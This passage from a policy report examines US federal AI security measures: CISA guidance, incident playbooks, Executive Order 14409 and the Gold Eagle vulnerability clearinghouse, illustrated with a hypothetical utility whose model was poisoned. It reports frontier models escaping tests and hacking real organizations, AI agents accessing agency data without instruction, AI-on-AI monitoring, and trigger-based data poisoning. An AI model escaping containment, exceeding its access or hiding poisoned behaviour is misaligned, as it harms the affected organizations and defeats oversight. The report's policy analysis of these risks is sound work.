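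The utility can also report to CISA. The agency's January 2025 collaboration playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report security incidents and vulnerabilities that involve AI, with checklists of what to include. The utility would describe the monitoring system, how the false readings got in, what the system did as a result and any traces the intruder left. The playbook comes from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other governments, which the agency can use to pass on a warning. This is the closest existing substitute for an AI-ISAC, but the utility can't be sure a smaller CISA would have someone available to study the model.

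CISA's rules do not yet require any of these reports. A 2022 law will require infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once CISA's final regulations take effect. The agency was still rescheduling public meetings on the regulations in May 2026. For now, the utility's lawyer can advise it on whether to report, and that advice might change if the 2015 law expires on December 11.

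Now suppose a hospital in another state uses the same vendor's system to monitor its ventilation, and the same intruder has fed that system false data too. The hospital reports the problem to Health-ISAC. Each center sees a break-in through a contractor and sends its members sensible advice about remote connections. Nobody notices that both systems learned from false data in the same way unless someone at CISA, the vendor or one of the centers compares the two cases.

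An AI-ISAC that received both reports would be much more likely to link them. Its analysts could ask the vendor to check every customer's system, warn operators in other sectors who use it, and tell the utility which readings to remove before it retrains the model. If the intruder had attacked only this utility, the AI-ISAC would have less to add, because WaterISAC could already warn other utilities about the contractor's connection.

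## Guidance, incident response and the sharing of vulnerabilities

The plan's other six items need no new institution, and DHS has produced the most for the one on guidance. Since July 2025, CISA has put its name to at least three AI security guides that companies can use. All three are mainly about preventing problems, but the plan asked for advice on what to do after one occurs.

### Guidance for companies

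CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), Australia's cybersecurity center and others published the first guide on December 3, 2025, according to the NSA, the Defense Department's electronic spying and cybersecurity agency. "Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology" covers the equipment and software that run physical machinery, such as pumps and turbines, so its natural readers are utilities and factories. As the title suggests, it is about adding AI to these systems securely, which is mostly work done before an incident.

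The second guide, "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services", came out on April 30, 2026 (NSA, 2026). It is for organizations that use AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing files with little supervision. CISA issued it with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to the newsletter TinyFish. Its main advice is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. For example, if an agent orders the wrong supplies for a hospital, the staff can undo the mistake if the hospital has set up beforehand a record of each order and a way to cancel it.

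In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's CAISSI (called CAISI in the plan) published advice for developers of the most advanced AI models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which companies test models. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organizations. The advice calls AI "Super Intelligence" because a September executive order made that the government's preferred term (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

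The agencies advise developers to strengthen the controls around their tests, hire independent auditors and avoid relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The last recommendation would change industry practice. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit evaluator METR, told Congress in October that developers depend almost entirely on AI for such monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies also ask companies to have policies on when to shut down a model or a test, and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart one.

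These last two recommendations are about response and come closest to what the plan called for. They would help a developer whose model has just broken out of a test, but not a water utility that has a poisoned model and needs to know which records to remove and whether it can trust the model in the meantime.

CISA has issued guidance for private companies, but most of it does not cover repair and response. Its January 2025 playbook on reporting AI incidents is more relevant, but it predates the plan. A more recent document may cover response. In a headline of December 1, 2026, listed in *Cyber Security Headlines, Official Warnings and Threat Levels*, Cybersecurity Dive reported CISA advice on "repelling agentic AI-fueled cyberattacks". That advice concerns attackers who use AI, so it counts only if "threats" in the plan is read loosely.

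### CISA's incident response playbooks

It is unclear whether CISA has revised its 2021 playbooks for federal civilian agencies to cover AI systems and add the consultations the plan called for.

Events in 2026 have made the revision more urgent. Nextgov/FCW reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. The 2021 incident playbook excludes purely unintentional incidents, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether it applies when an AI agent breaks into an agency's network without human instruction. Either way, they would have to find out what the agent had accessed and shut it out. A good revision would settle the question by basing the agency's response on what happened to its systems, regardless of intent.

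CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 sets new rules for when federal civilian agencies must check whether attackers got into a system before the agency patched it, according to a CISA bulletin. The directive overlaps with the playbook on vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, but it does not replace the changes in the plan.

### AI software flaws, the hackathon and help for developers

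Executive Order 14306 gave DHS until November 1, 2025, to add AI software flaws to its existing vulnerability processes and to share traces of break-ins. It is unclear whether DHS met that deadline.

Handling reports of flaws in AI products fits fairly easily into CISA's existing work. People already report software flaws through its platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), and could report bugs in AI products there too. In July 2026 CISA also joined the NSA and Japanese and Dutch agencies in publishing a guide for software suppliers on working with researchers who report flaws, according to the NSA (2026). The guide covers software in general, and an AI company could follow it. Sharing traces of tampering is harder, because someone has to work out what the tampering looks like before they can warn others about a tampered model, and a platform for reporting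 bugs does not do that.

It is also unclear whether DHS and its partners have held the hackathon.

There is some evidence of effort to protect AI developers. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, by Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in government, reports that CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative has an AI initiative that works with leading AI companies on cyber defense. The October guidance also advises developers, but on keeping models from getting out of tests, while the plan was about protecting the companies' innovations.

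Trump has since given much of that work to officials outside DHS, which the plan had named as one of the leaders. A memorandum he signed on June 5, 2026, directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Horizon lists what the NSA's AI Security Center could do for willing companies, including help with vetting staff and defending against "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. This is close to what the plan described, so the item may progress without DHS doing much.

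### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Unlike the Action Plan, it assigns DHS duties with deadlines.

| Duty | Part played by DHS | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue directives and guidance to defend civilian federal systems and widen access to security tools | Leads, through CISA | July 2, 2026 | CISA issued a directive and announced AI access for federal partners |
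| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Consulted; the Treasury leads | July 2, 2026 | White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14 |
| Look for federal grants that could pay for AI tools to detect flaws | CISA helps the White House budget office | July 2, 2026 | Unclear |
| Create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system for early government access | Shares the lead with the Treasury and the Defense Department | August 1, 2026 | Unclear whether fully running in August |

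The first duty is the largest for DHS. Besides defending federal systems, CISA must help states and infrastructure operators get security tools. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, the tools can include "covered frontier models", which are AI models whose hacking abilities pass a government threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and others.

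CISA moved quickly on part of this. About a week after the signing, acting director Nick Andersen said federal partners would get access to an AI platform within days, according to IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes a directive, apparently Directive 26-04, that CISA issued after the order to encourage agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first. CISA's revised timetable ranges from three days for high-risk flaws to 60 days for minor ones, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It is less clear what rural hospitals and small utilities have received.

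The early-access system lets a developer give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement. Defense One (2026) noted that an NSA official's remarks in August did not establish that the system was fully operational or that any company had submitted a model.

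The order provides no money. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is supposed to start work before anyone reports a flaw, by coordinating who scans which software so that companies and agencies don't all search the same code.

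Suppose an AI tool at a bank finds a flaw in a free, widely used program for reading invoices. The flaw lets an attacker take over a computer that opens a specially made invoice. Two days later, a hospital's AI tool finds the same flaw, and both organizations report it to Gold Eagle.

Gold Eagle's software recognizes duplicate reports and helps check that a reported flaw is real. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) explains that a valid report can then open a case in VINCE if it is suitable for coordinated disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing anything.

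VINCE belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. An institute spokesman told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would rank the reports before passing them to the CERT Coordination Center, the institute's team that works with software makers. The center's analysts could then contact the volunteers who maintain the invoice program. According to a White House official in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, engineers from industry and government are also supposed to help decide which flaws are most urgent and fix them.

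Once the volunteers have a fix, Gold Eagle is meant to tell those who need it, such as software companies that have built the invoice program into their own products. It can't make anyone install the fix. It also doesn't handle attacks in progress, which organizations should still report through the usual incident channels, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

### What officials have settled since the launch

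The White House launched Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, without having said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media.

CISA answered the last of these a month later, in a fact sheet dated August 14. The fact sheet said that Gold Eagle would supplement VINCE, which remains CISA's main tool for coordinated disclosure, and that people with conventional reports should keep using VINCE directly.

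It is still somewhat unclear who is in charge day to day. The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, and CISA says it helps run it. By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* was describing the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers, but a company can't tell from that whom to call when a case stalls.

The reports need protection because they describe unfixed flaws. At the launch, officials were still building a way to distribute the reports without leaks, and it is unclear whether they have finished. Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) reported that the White House declined to name the participating companies. SC Media expected Anthropic to be one of them.

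Participation is voluntary, and companies that report a flaw depend largely on the 2015 information-sharing law for protection, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That law is now due to expire on December 11, and a senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Even with the law in force, reporting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, a cybersecurity lawyer warned in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026). Shane Barney, a former security chief at a DHS agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that companies need clearer protection, especially when a flaw has no fix.

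### The case for Gold Eagle and the doubts about it

The government argues that AI now finds flaws faster than people can deal with them. The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle would cut duplicate scanning and tell defenders which problems to fix first. Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, while the security company Mandiant found in March that patches came an average of seven days after the attacks. Small operators might benefit most, since a town's water department is unlikely to have anyone who can sort through thousands of reports.

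Several experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive doubted that Gold Eagle would help much with scanning. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was out of date because organizations had become much better at using AI to recognize real flaws. The experts saw more value in the steps after scanning. Lorenc said telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was an important job for the government.

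Critics also questioned putting the Treasury in charge. The Treasury was chosen partly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws. But Moussouris said software makers and researchers trust CISA and the CERT Coordination Center after decades of working with them, and have no such history with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA and saw no need for a new clearinghouse. Some of the skeptics have a stake in this, since private companies, including Chainguard, are building their own systems for coordinating fixes.

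The most serious doubt is whether there are enough human analysts. Gold Eagle's software may sort reports very quickly, but analysts must then handle the cases, and Moussouris said that the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough of them, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The White House presented Gold Eagle's use of "existing authorities and resources" as a strength, but without new money, reports may just wait at a later stage. CISA is also losing experience in this area. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that the chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, was due to start another job in November.

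A large collection of unfixed flaws would also attract spies and criminals, who could find many targets by breaking into one database. That is a reason to finish the data protection before accepting many more reports. Moussouris also urged the government to record a baseline so that people can tell whether the program works. The launch statement gave no figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle had received or fixed.

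### Why it meets the Action Plan's request only in part

The plan called for federal agencies to share "known AI vulnerabilities" with companies in a consolidated way. Gold Eagle provides a common route of this kind and brings together several agencies and private companies.

However, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse mainly deals with ordinary software flaws. The order refers to "scanning for software vulnerabilities" and distributing patches, and CISA's fact sheet refers to "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", meaning that people use AI to find and report the flaws. The Congressional Research Service's summary is less precise. It states that the clearinghouse will centralize information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", so someone who read only that summary could easily think Gold Eagle was designed for poisoned models.

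Gold Eagle could still help with some AI products. If the invoice program in the example were part of a chatbot, Gold Eagle could handle the same bug in the same way. A poisoned model would be much harder to handle. Engineers can test a software flaw by running the program and seeing whether the attack works, but a poisoned model may behave normally until its input contains the one pattern the attacker chose. There may also be no patch to distribute, because each customer may have trained the model on different records. The analysts would need access to the model and its training data, and they would have to explain in their warning how to look for similar tampering elsewhere.

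The plan also called for the government to share information with companies. Gold Eagle sends out advice and fixes, but Executive Order 14409 does not require agencies to share the flaws they already know about. If the NSA learned of a way to corrupt a popular AI model, the order would not require it to tell the hospitals that use that model.
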